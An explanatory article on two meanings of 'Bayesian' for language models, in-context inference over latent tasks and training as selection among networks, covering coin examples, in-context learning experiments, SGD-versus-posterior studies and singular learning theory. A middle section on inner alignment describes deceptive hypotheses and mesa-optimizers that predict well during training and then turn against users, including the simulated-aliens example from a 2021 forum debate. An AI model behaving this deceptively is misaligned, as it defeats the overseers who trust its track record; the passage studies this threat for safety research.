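# Two senses in which language models are called Bayesian: inference within a context and selection by training

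## Bayesian prediction, and the two things called Bayesian in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Bayesian prediction is a statistical method that averages the predictions of several rival explanations of the data, weighting each by the explanation's probability. Researchers have connected the two in two different claims. The first is that a trained network predicts how a prompt continues as though it were weighing the sources that could have produced the prompt. The second is that training produces a given network with about the same probability that Bayesian statistics, applied to whole networks, would assign to it.

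The two claims share a vocabulary, so readers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about the other. The mistake matters in AI safety because mathematicians can prove limits on how far a deceptive explanation can mislead a Bayesian predictor, but such a proof applies to a language model only if some part of the model is a Bayesian predictor of the kind the proof describes.

### Weighing hypotheses

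Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Someone draws a coin, tosses it twice and gets two heads. How likely is a third toss to land heads?

Each of the two rules ("heads 90% of the time", "heads 10% of the time") is a hypothesis, meaning one candidate rule for predicting the data. The weight a hypothesis has before any data come in is its prior, here 1/2 for each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that then arrived. For two heads that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the first rule and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new weights are the posterior:

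posterior weight = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

With equal priors, the posterior is 81/82 for the first rule and 1/82 for the second. The forecast for the next toss averages the two rules by those weights, (81/82 × 0.9) + (1/82 × 0.1) = 73/82, or about 0.89. A predictor that does this at every step is a Bayesian mixture. Its forecast starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.82 after one head and 0.89 after two. If the third toss were tails, the forecast would fall back to 0.82, since one tail cancels one head.

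A statistician can use the same posterior in other ways. She can keep only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, and forecast 0.9. Or she can make a posterior draw, which means picking one hypothesis at random with probability equal to its posterior weight. Her forecast is then 0.9 with probability 81/82 and 0.1 with probability 1/82. Over many draws the forecasts average 0.89, but no single draw gives that forecast. The difference matters little for coins, but it becomes important when the hypotheses are whole neural networks and training produces exactly one of them.

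The mixture also has a property called dominance, which means that the probability it gives any sequence of data is at least the probability under the true hypothesis times that hypothesis's prior weight. Before the first toss, the mixture gave two heads a probability of 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. If the coin is of the first kind, the lower bound is 0.81 × 1/2 = 0.405. The bound holds however many wrong hypotheses are in the mixture, because their contributions are never negative.

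Dominance is useful only under realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight. Statisticians call a case "M-closed" when one of the candidate models is true but nobody knows which. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on a statistics blog, gives the posterior-weighted average as the sensible forecast for that case. In other cases the average can be badly wrong. Suppose the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. In 100 tosses, one side will commonly lead by ten tosses, which puts the odds at about 3.5 billion to one in favour of the rule that matches that side. The mixture would then put almost all its weight on a false rule and forecast a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 when the true probability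 is 0.5.

### Two places where a language model meets data

A language model consists of a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, called the architecture, and a large set of adjustable numbers, called the weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Developers start from random weights and show the network a great deal of text. At each position they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so the loss is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which here includes variants such as Adam) then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of text, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers normally stop adjusting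 the weights when they put the model into use, so users interact with a frozen network.

A language model's predictions depend on the text in its context, even when its weights are fixed. It has to spread its probability widely after the single word "The", but it can predict the next clause rather well after three pages of a contract. Data therefore affect a language model first in training, by changing its weights, and then in the prompt or context, by changing only its predictions. One claim that language models are Bayesian is about training, and the other is about inference within a context.

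The in-context sense is the claim that a trained network, with fixed weights, predicts by averaging over the tasks that could have produced the text so far. A latent task is the unobserved source, topic, author or function behind a text. If a prompt lists English words each followed by a French one, the latent task might be translation, or it might be a vocabulary list that will soon switch to German. The network would assign some probability to each and update it with every line. The prior reflects how common each kind of source was in the training text. Researchers can test the claim when they know the tasks, because they can compute the exact mixture and compare the network's predictions with it. The Bayes gap is how much worse the network predicts than that mixture, on average over its training distribution.

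The training sense is the claim that training arrives at a given network about as often as a Bayesian posterior over networks would choose it. Each hypothesis is an entire network, and the data are the whole training set. The prior is the probability each network has before training, which depends on the architecture and the random distribution of starting weights. Strict Bayesian learning would keep every network and average their predictions, but nobody builds large language models that way. The introductory LessWrong post *basics of bayesian learning* points out that Bayesian inference is in general NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), and that it agrees with SGD in certain limits but not in realistic models. The training sense can therefore only be a claim that SGD finds networks with frequencies similar to those of posterior draws.

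| | In-context sense | Training sense |
|---|---|---|
| What the hypotheses are | Latent tasks that could have produced the text | Whole networks, each with its own way of predicting |
| Where the prior comes from | The mix of sources in the training text, as the network has absorbed it | The architecture and the random distribution of starting weights |
| What counts as data | The tokens in the context so far | The entire training set |
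| When updating happens | While the frozen network reads, token by token | During training; it stops when the weights freeze |
| What comes out | An average over tasks | One network, comparable to a posterior draw |

The coin example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose a laboratory trains a small network on millions of records of tosses, each made with a fresh coin from the bag. The in-context sense implies that the trained network, shown two heads, will give a probability of about 0.89 for a third. The training sense concerns how often repeated training runs would end at each of the possible networks that fit the records about equally well, and it implies no particular probability for the next toss. Training could produce a network that outputs 0.89 without resembling a draw from the posterior over networks. It could also match that posterior perfectly and still produce a network that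 predicts tosses poorly, if none of the networks available to it could count heads.

### The deceptive hypothesis

A deceptive hypothesis predicts as well as the true one until a moment it selects, then predicts falsely to serve an aim of its own. This description fits elaborate computations, some of which might plan ahead, more naturally than it fits a rule for coins. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, explained the background to this worry on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers choose a loss function, but the trained network may itself search for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one in the loss function. Hubinger and co-authors named such a network a mesa-optimizer, and named the task of making its objective match the loss function the inner alignment problem. (Outer alignment is the separate task of choosing a loss function that captures what people want.) A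 mesa-optimizer with a different objective could have reason to predict well throughout training, since training selects for good predictions.

The coin example can include a crude deceptive rule, which gives heads 0.9 for the first thousand tosses and 0.1 from then on. In this version the coin really is of the 0.9 kind, and the honest 0.9 rule has nine times the prior weight of the deceptive one. The two rules make identical forecasts for the first thousand tosses, so the odds stay at nine to one. On toss 1,001 the mixture gives heads 0.82 instead of 0.90, a modest error, and if heads comes up, the odds against the deceptive rule rise to 81 to one. If the prior weights are reversed, the first thousand tosses again leave the odds unchanged. The mixture then gives heads only 0.18 on toss 1,001, and it takes two heads in a row from there before the odds favour the honest rule by nine to one.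 The size of the damage depends on the ratio of the prior weights and on how much harm one or two bad forecasts can do.

Since the deceptive rule passes every test until the moment it turns harmful, good past performance cannot exclude it. A bound is attractive because it is a proved limit on the damage that holds whether or not anyone identifies the deceptive rule. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio adds a practical motive. Bengio argues that treaties and regulation will not stop every bad actor, so society will need defensive AI systems and must build them without creating the danger they are meant to counter. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, wrote in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that most work on inner alignment had been informal or semi-formal, and that this had led to misconceptions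 about the problem itself.

### A misreading in February 2021

One misunderstanding concerned the distinction in the table. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Michael Cohen (2021) announced a paper on a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human. The post appeared on 18 February, the day after the listed date of Hubinger's podcast interview. The learner keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and asks the demonstrator for help when plausible models predict different next actions. Cohen assumed realizability and offered a theorem limiting what a mesa-optimizer among those models could bring about.

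Hubinger first took the Bayesian learner in the theorem to be the trained model, and objected, "I think you've just assumed the entire inner alignment problem away." In practice, Hubinger argued, developers train a network and hope that the biases of the training process lead to one that does the right thing. They cannot guarantee that the result is a perfect Bayesian, or anything else in particular, and Hubinger regarded that lack of control as the inner alignment problem.

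Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the Bayesian part of Cohen's set-up is the updating procedure that selects among models. The models it selects can themselves be optimizers, so the procedure can pick a bad one. Shah's example was a model that simulates an alien civilization. The aliens work out that they are inside a simulation, predict well so that the updating will favour them, and eventually turn against whoever relies on their predictions. Cohen's algorithm rules this out with some probability. Shah thought this was clearly a step towards a solution, though he agreed with Hubinger that it mostly did not address what makes inner alignment hard in practice. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on alignment, called the objection "completely unfair", arguing that the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians and that we can learn something from solving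 it in that case.

Hubinger conceded the point, writing "I think I just misunderstood the setup then", and withdrew the original comment in a note at the top. Hubinger accepted that modeling gradient descent as Bayesian is relevant, but still held that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent falls short of being a perfect Bayesian, a claim that became a separate dispute.

Hubinger stated the two readings most clearly later in the thread, prompted by a reply from Cohen. Cohen had been told that the analysis made sense if the training process was the Bayesian part, and answered that the alternative was hard to understand. On one reading, the Bayesian learner represents what people want a trained model to be doing, and the next problem is how to train something that works that way. On the other, it represents how people want the training process to work, and the next problem is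 how to build such a process. Hubinger wondered whether the distinction was pedantic, but had good reason to insist on it, because people can judge whether a mathematical model's assumptions are reasonable only after settling what real thing the model is supposed to represent.

Hubinger's two readings concern what a piece of mathematics is meant to describe, and both are phrased as aims for designers. The in-context sense and the training sense are claims about existing language models, so evidence can count for or against them. Both pairs nevertheless concern the same objects, and the same lesson about assumptions applies. For a mixture over tasks, realizability means that the frozen network gives some weight to the source that produced the text in its prompt. For a mixture over networks, it means that some network with positive prior weight predicts according to the true distribution. An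 experiment on how a frozen network uses its prompt could test the first assumption without testing the second.

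## The view that a trained model infers the task from its context

The case for the in-context sense starts with the loss function. Under one assumption about where training sequences come from, a short calculation shows that the network with the lowest possible loss predicts using a Bayesian mixture over tasks.

### Why the mixture has the lowest loss

The assumption is that a task is drawn at random from a fixed distribution for each training sequence, and the sequence is then generated from that task. The network is given the sequence but never the task. Azizian and Hasan (2026) model training data this way in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, with the distribution of tasks as the prior.

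Among the training sequences that begin with a context c, meaning the tokens so far, each task's share is its posterior weight, by Bayes' rule. The frequency with which token y comes next in these sequences, written m(y | c), is therefore the average of the tasks' probabilities for y, weighted by these posteriors, so m is the Bayesian mixture.

Suppose a network gives y the probability q(y | c). Its expected log-loss on this context is

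−Σ m(y | c) log q(y | c) = H(m) + KL(m ‖ q)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. H(m), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the next token is even for the best predictor, and no choice of network changes it. KL(m ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of m × log(m ÷ q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals m. Since this holds for every context that can occur in training, only the mixture reaches the lowest total loss. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove the version for whole sequences: on data from the mixture, a predictor's expected excess loss is the sum of these divergences over all positions. That sum is the Bayes gap in units of log-loss.

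The result for the bag of coins can be checked by counting. Out of a million records of tosses, about 410,000 begin with two heads, and about 365,000 of those, or 89%, continue with a third. Any network that minimises the loss must therefore assign a probability of 0.89 to a third head after two heads, regardless of which optimiser found it or what arithmetic it performs internally.

The penalty for departing from the mixture depends on the context. After two heads, an output of 0.5 raises the expected loss by about half a bit, while an output of 0.9, the forecast of the single most probable coin, raises it by less than a thousandth of a bit. Before the first toss, forecasting from one coin alone would raise it by 0.74 bits. Training therefore pushes a network hard towards averaging only where the context leaves real doubt about the task.

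The calculation identifies the minimum but doesn't show that training reaches it. An architecture may be unable to represent the mixture, or SGD may stop before reaching it, so the remaining evidence has to come from experiments.

### Amortized inference

A statistician with a new dataset usually starts inference from scratch. For all but simple problems, this means using a slow method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from the posterior by a long random walk. Amortized inference moves this computation into training. A network trained on many simulated datasets learns to map a dataset directly to a forecast, and each new dataset then requires only one pass through the network. On the in-context view, a language model is an amortized predictor for text.

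In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on regression problems. Twenty related datasets of 50 points each preceded each target dataset and carried information about the prior. For linear regression, with priors from the training range, the network's forecasts were almost the same as those of an MCMC method that had the correct family of models built in. The researchers also checked that the network used the related datasets correctly. With the target dataset fixed, its forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor with the true prior than to those of one that pooled all the data as evidence about a single task.

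A network without the related datasets did worse, because training had fixed its prior in the weights. Unlike a statistician, the user of an ordinary amortized network cannot replace the prior before starting work.

### From coins to documents

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to language models to explain in-context learning, the ability of a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 can do this even though nobody trained it to learn from examples. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

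Xie and colleagues model each training document as having a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, in which a name is followed by a nationality and then an occupation. The concept sets the parameters of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict a document well, a network has to infer the document's concept. They assume that the network fits the training distribution exactly. By the calculation above, the network is then the exact mixture over concepts, so they only need to work out what that mixture does with a prompt.

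Inferring the concept from a prompt is difficult because prompts do not look like documents. A biography that has just given a nationality does not normally jump to another person's name, so a list of examples is improbable text under every concept. The proof compares the prompt's true concept with each wrong one. After n examples, the likelihood of the wrong concept divided by that of the true one behaves like exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the evidence against the wrong concept within each example outweighs the distortion from the unnatural joins between examples, r is negative and the ratio shrinks to zero as n grows. The posterior then settles on the true concept, and the mixture ranks the right answer first. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text per join. The theorem requires the prompt's concept to be among those in training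 (realizability), and it covers only which answer ranks first, not how much probability that answer receives.

Xie and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic text from five such concepts, about ten million tokens in 1,000 documents. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when prompts came from concepts absent from training. The second failure fits the Bayesian account fairly well, since a hypothesis with zero prior weight keeps zero weight whatever the prompt contains.

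### Measuring the Bayes gap

For ordinary text nobody knows the true sources, so nobody can compute the exact mixture. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, worked instead with regression problems, where they could. A prompt in their set-up is a list of inputs and noisy outputs followed by a new input, and the network must predict the function's value there. They measure error by squared distance, for which the best predictor is the posterior mean, and they split the average error into two parts:

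error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

Here, the Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the exact mixture's. The posterior variance is the error the exact mixture makes because the context does not fully identify the function. More training can shrink the gap but not the variance, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

The same identity holds for the coins. After two heads, the posterior variance of the coin's bias (its true probability of heads) is 0.00771. A network that outputs 0.9 instead of 0.8902 adds a squared gap of 0.0000952, for a total of 0.0078. Calculating the network's expected squared error directly gives the same total, since the network has a 1 in 82 chance of being wrong by 0.8.

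The main experiment mixed two families of function in equal parts. One was linear in five inputs, and the other was linear after each input had passed through the S-shaped function tanh. The network, a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type, was trained on 12.8 million prompts with up to 15 examples each. Its Bayes gap on 1,000 new prompts was then below 0.01. With about three or four examples in the prompt, its error was almost as low as that of an "oracle", a Bayesian predictor given the correct family in advance. It needed so few examples partly because the coefficients centred on +3 in one family and on −3 in the other, which makes the two fairly easy to tell apart.

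In smaller runs, the gap generally fell as training prompts became more numerous or longer. A formula that used both the number and length of prompts accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas that used only one accounted for 3% or less. Wakayama and Suzuki also prove an upper bound on the gap that depends on both, but only for a simplified transformer that weights all examples equally.

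They then added a third family, which makes the task harder to identify. The mean squared errors at the lowest noise level were as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Exact mixture | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

The transformer's error tracks the mixture's as both fall more than a hundredfold. After one example, both do much worse than the oracle, and a network that committed to one guess about the family would have no particular reason to match the mixture in that case. With five examples, however, the transformer's error is still about 40% above the mixture's.

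In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Siddhartha R. (2026) tested whether a network can also choose between whole classes of rule. The test used a class in which any rule that takes A to B also takes B to A. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.01 bits of the exact Bayesian predictor's uncertainty, averaged over three training runs, even when the symbols changed meaning in every episode. A similar approach had no trouble inverting a permutation, but when the task combined inversion with modular arithmetic, it got only 18.6% of answers right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. So training does not always reach the minimum that the calculation identifies, even in a small and tidy problem.

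Siddhartha R. also tested frontier language models on the same tasks. Their behaviour was roughly Bayesian, but their calibration error was about 55 times larger. That figure is a rough estimate based on the top five token probabilities and a small number of samples. Most of the close agreement comes from small networks trained on one known mixture, and the evidence on large language models is more mixed.

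### The objection from symmetry

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested large models for symmetries that exact Bayesian predictions must have when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable, unlike the words of a sentence. After a given number of tosses, a Bayesian forecast of the next one depends on how many came up heads, not on their order.

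It also has the martingale property. If a predictor with this property generates more data itself, adds them to the context and forecasts again, the new forecast must equal the old one when averaged over everything it could have generated. After two heads, for example, the mixture over coins gives heads a probability of 0.890. If it then generates a third head, its forecast rises to 0.899, and if it generates a tail, its forecast falls to 0.82. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.890. A predictor's own output contains no new information about the coin, so it should not shift the forecast on average.

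Falck and colleagues illustrate why a failure would matter with a drug trial in which a language model fills in the outcomes of patients not yet treated. If the forecast drifts as the model generates patients, the trial's conclusion depends on how many patients the model generates and in which order.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 binary outcomes and let each model continue. Over the next 25 outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over the next 100, the models fell outside that range more often. With data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecast in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the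 hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

How much this refutes depends on what the latent tasks are. The martingale test assumes that the model should treat the data as exchangeable. A mixture over the sources of web text should not fully do so, because web text contains few pure sequences of coin tosses and many lists that soon turn into something else. Falck and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which a model has a small chance of leaving the task at each step. The chance that it has left then grows with length, and at 1% per step it reaches 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. They therefore kept most of their tests short and still found violations.

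If this defence lets any drift count as the correct inference about some unknown mix of web pages, experiments on large models can hardly count against the in-context sense. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also gone through instruction tuning, extra training to follow users' requests, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why they did worse than the largest GPT-3. The log-loss calculation applies to predicting the training text, and it guarantees nothing about a model that developers have since trained towards other goals.

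### Replies to the objection

Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, and ask how much this increases their prediction loss. They prove that a predictor's average excess log-loss over a Bayesian predictor has two parts. One is the excess that would remain if its forecasts were averaged over all orders of the data, and the other is the added loss from using only the order in which the data arrive. If the total excess is small, the predictor's forecasts can therefore depend only slightly, on average, on the order of the data.

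On sequences of 256 random binary symbols, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps any forecast from reaching zero. These low figures do not by themselves favour a Bayesian reading, because after 256 symbols a rule that forecasts the observed frequency gives nearly the same answer as the Bayesian mixture. Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with that rule at shorter lengths. After four binary symbols, the 7B model's forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the rule's by 0.134 bits, which is better evidence. However, the Bayesian fit is looser at short lengths. With four possible symbols, the divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.116 bits after four symbols and 0.005 after 256.

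They traced much of the order effect to positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands in the sequence. Small transformers trained without it gave the same forecasts regardless of order, to within rounding error. Wakayama and Suzuki had removed positional embeddings from their network, so their experiment excluded one source of order effects. The penalty from order effects is not always small in practice. When Chlon and colleagues gave models unordered pieces of evidence for factual questions, averaging over orders reduced the loss by about 0.01 nats per token for Llama-3.1-8B but by about 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

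Chlon and colleagues could also read the running count of symbols almost perfectly from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. When they transplanted the relevant part of that activity from one prompt to another, most of the difference between the two prompts' forecasts carried over. The model therefore uses the counts, but a rule that forecasts from raw frequencies would need the same counts, so the finding does not show that the model computes a posterior.

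Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, which are closer to how people use these models. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the context. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn separately from the model removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. It also shows only that the model's forecasts are consistent with one another, so a model that drifted to a wrong answer and stayed there would pass the test from then on.

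The objection still has support. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models' beliefs are consistent with one another and whether the models recover a posterior that the experimenters had fixed. They found that the models generally violate Bayes' rule. A model could miss the experimenters' posterior because its training text implied a different prior. Inconsistent beliefs are harder to explain, and they are evidence against any claim that a large language model follows Bayes' rule whenever it processes a prompt. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that, on some simple data, a large model's next-token probabilities are close to those of a Bayesian mixture.

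### Averages over familiar contexts

Both the log-loss calculation and the Bayes gap weight each context by how often it occurs in training. In the coin example, the exact mixture forecasts 0.5 after ten heads followed by ten tails, because the evidence cancels. That record occurs only about once in 29 billion, so a training set of a few million records almost certainly doesn't include it. The network may have learned to count heads and tails and so forecast correctly, but if it hasn't, the mistake will barely affect its training loss.

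Xie and colleagues' results include an example of this. They tested networks on prompts that were improbable as training text. A 12-layer transformer with a validation loss of 1.33 answered 81% of the prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network, answered 96% correctly despite a slightly worse loss of 1.35.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that when inputs come from a different distribution than in training, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the size of the shift, with a constant that depends on how sensitive the network is to its inputs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests one kind of shift, a change in sequence length. A small transformer trained on 20-token sequences from hidden Markov models matched the exact posterior's uncertainty almost perfectly at that length, and its error grew gradually at 30 and 50 tokens. Azizian and Hasan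 find that a prior with more weight on extreme training tasks helps a network identify unfamiliar tasks but makes it generalise worse when training data are scarce. Some regression transformers behave as if their prior were broader than their training tasks.

Larger shifts can reverse a benefit. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict air temperatures using data from the first half of 2019, holding back the last two weeks. On those two weeks, adding two related datasets to the context improved the log-loss from −1.28 to −2.06 (log-loss can be negative for continuous quantities). On the second half of the year, the same addition worsened it from −0.39 to 7.13.

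Even without any shift, the average error can be small when rare errors are large. A squared error of 50 on one prompt in 10,000 would add only 0.005 to a Bayes gap, and a test on 1,000 random prompts would include none of those prompts about 90% of the time.

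## The view that training picks networks as a Bayesian posterior would

Rare contexts barely affect the loss, so networks with almost the same loss can make very different predictions in them. The training sense of "Bayesian" is the claim that SGD selects among these networks roughly as a draw from a Bayesian posterior would. The argument for this claim starts from the observation that random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

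### From weights to functions

A network's weights are a list of numbers, and its function is the rule that turns inputs into outputs. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can give the same function. For example, a network with a single weight w might output max(0, w × x) and receive only positive inputs x. Every negative w then gives the function that always outputs zero, while each positive w gives a different function. Drawing w at random from a bell curve centred on zero therefore gives the zero function half the time.

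Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, stated the training sense in terms of three probabilities. One is the prior P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. For the one-weight network, the zero function has a prior of 1/2.

The posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability of f given a training set S. Mingard and colleagues worked with classifiers and noiseless labels, so they set the likelihood to 1 if f labels every training example correctly and to 0 if it makes any mistake. Bayes' rule then reduces to

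P_B(f|S) = P(f) ÷ P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total prior of all functions that fit. In principle, anyone could sample from this posterior by generating random networks and throwing away those that get a training example wrong. The data only eliminate functions. If two functions fit S and one has a thousand times the prior of the other, it also has a thousand times the posterior.

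The third probability, P_SGD(f|S), is the chance that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at f. SGD follows the slope of the loss and never compares functions, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to reproduce P_B. Mingard and colleagues say they would not expect the two probabilities to match for an arbitrary learning method.

### Counting trained classifiers

To compare the two probabilities, they counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a small test set, usually of 100 examples. With two possible labels, there are 2^100 such functions, or about 10^30. In each setting they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from fresh random weights, normally stopping each one after the first pass through the data that left it with no training errors. They then counted how often each function appeared.

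| Data | Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Even or odd | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | Which of two groups of garments | Fully connected and convolutional | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb, film reviews | Positive or negative | LSTM | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere measurements | Structure or none | Fully connected | 301 | 50 |

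The posterior was harder to estimate, since random weights would almost never label 10,000 digits correctly. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. Random networks approach such a distribution as their layers grow wider, and there is an exact formula for updating it on data when the loss is squared error. Cross-entropy, the log-loss used to train language models, required a further approximation, and the estimated posterior matched the training results less closely.

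On MNIST with squared error, a million SGD runs and a million posterior samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples, and a given function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. The average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of about 10^-30, so SGD and the posterior both concentrated on the same tiny group of the functions that fit.

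The functions in that group also have low test error. More than half of the 10^30 functions misclassify between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images, and only about one in 10^25 misclassifies three or fewer. The SGD networks had an average error of 1.88%, and the posterior samples 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because their prior strongly favours simple functions, and that SGD adds little further bias. The correlation held, with varying strength, for the other three datasets and for the optimisers Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop.

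These results all concern small classifiers. The IMDb network read text, but it gave one label per review and was not a language model. The comparison is also coarse, because it counts two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 images of digits, even if they disagree on every other image. A finer comparison soon becomes impractical, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

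### Where the match loosens

P_B does not depend on the optimiser or batch size, so any effect of those choices is a departure from it. Mingard and colleagues measured several such effects. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the learning rate four times larger reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. They call such effects second-order, which is fair when the probabilities span dozens of orders of magnitude, but a factor of ten matters more when two functions have similar priors.

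Replacing 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones produced a much larger gap. SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but also many with low probability. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average error was 5.8% for the posterior samples and 13.4% for SGD.

Mingard and colleagues explain both the match and its failure by picturing the loss as a landscape over the weights, where a basin is a region around a low point. The posterior of a function corresponds to the volume of weights that compute it, while P_SGD corresponds to the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. These differ, but if one basin is 10^20 times larger than another, SGD is likely to reach the larger one first whatever the local details. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so the details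 affect the outcome more. The paper compares this with the evolution of RNA molecules, in which the shapes that natural selection reaches first tend to be the ones that random sequences produce most often. The argument is informal, but it predicts that the training sense should hold best where the prior is most lopsided.

Langevin dynamics provides a more exact link. This procedure adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight at each step of gradient descent. With small steps, a penalty on large weights that acts as the prior, and enough time, it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that the discrete-step version differs from plain SGD only in the source of the noise. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of a batch and has its own structure.

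### Singular learning theory

Mingard and colleagues could count exact matches because their functions were short strings of labels. A language model outputs probabilities, and two settings of its weights rarely give exactly the same ones. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with this by measuring how much of the weight space lies close to a good network. It starts from a posterior over weights:

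p(w) ∝ φ(w) × exp(−n × L_n(w))

Here w stands for all the weights together, φ(w) is their prior density, n is the number of training examples and L_n(w) is the average loss on them. Adding up p(w) over a whole basin gives the basin's share of the posterior. The negative logarithm of that sum, before rescaling, is the basin's free energy, and a basin with lower free energy has a larger share. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the formula for large n:

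free energy = n × L_n(w*) + λ × log n + smaller terms

where w* is the best point in the basin. The first term charges the basin for fitting the data badly, and the second charges it for complexity. The number λ is the local learning coefficient.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as ε, the amount by which their loss may exceed the minimum, gets smaller. If the loss is w² for a single weight, the good values form an interval whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter, the width is proportional to the fourth root of ε, and λ is 1/4. If the loss is (u + w)² for two weights, only their sum matters, so the good weights form a strip and λ is 1/2. It would be 1 if the data determined each weight separately. In general, λ is d/2 when the data fully determine a network's d weights, and redundancy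 among the weights lowers it.

When two basins have the same loss, a difference of 1 in λ multiplies the odds between them by about n. When the losses differ, the favored basin can change as data accumulate. Suppose one basin has a loss 0.001 nats per example higher than another but a λ that is lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, the simpler basin's worse fit adds 10 to its free energy relative to the other's, and its lower λ subtracts 460, so it holds nearly all the posterior. With a million examples, the worse fit adds 1,000 and the lower λ subtracts 691, so the more accurate basin holds nearly all of it. The switch comes at around 670,000 examples. Because the posterior depends exponentially on the free energy, almost all of it moves from one basin to the other over a fairly narrow range of n.

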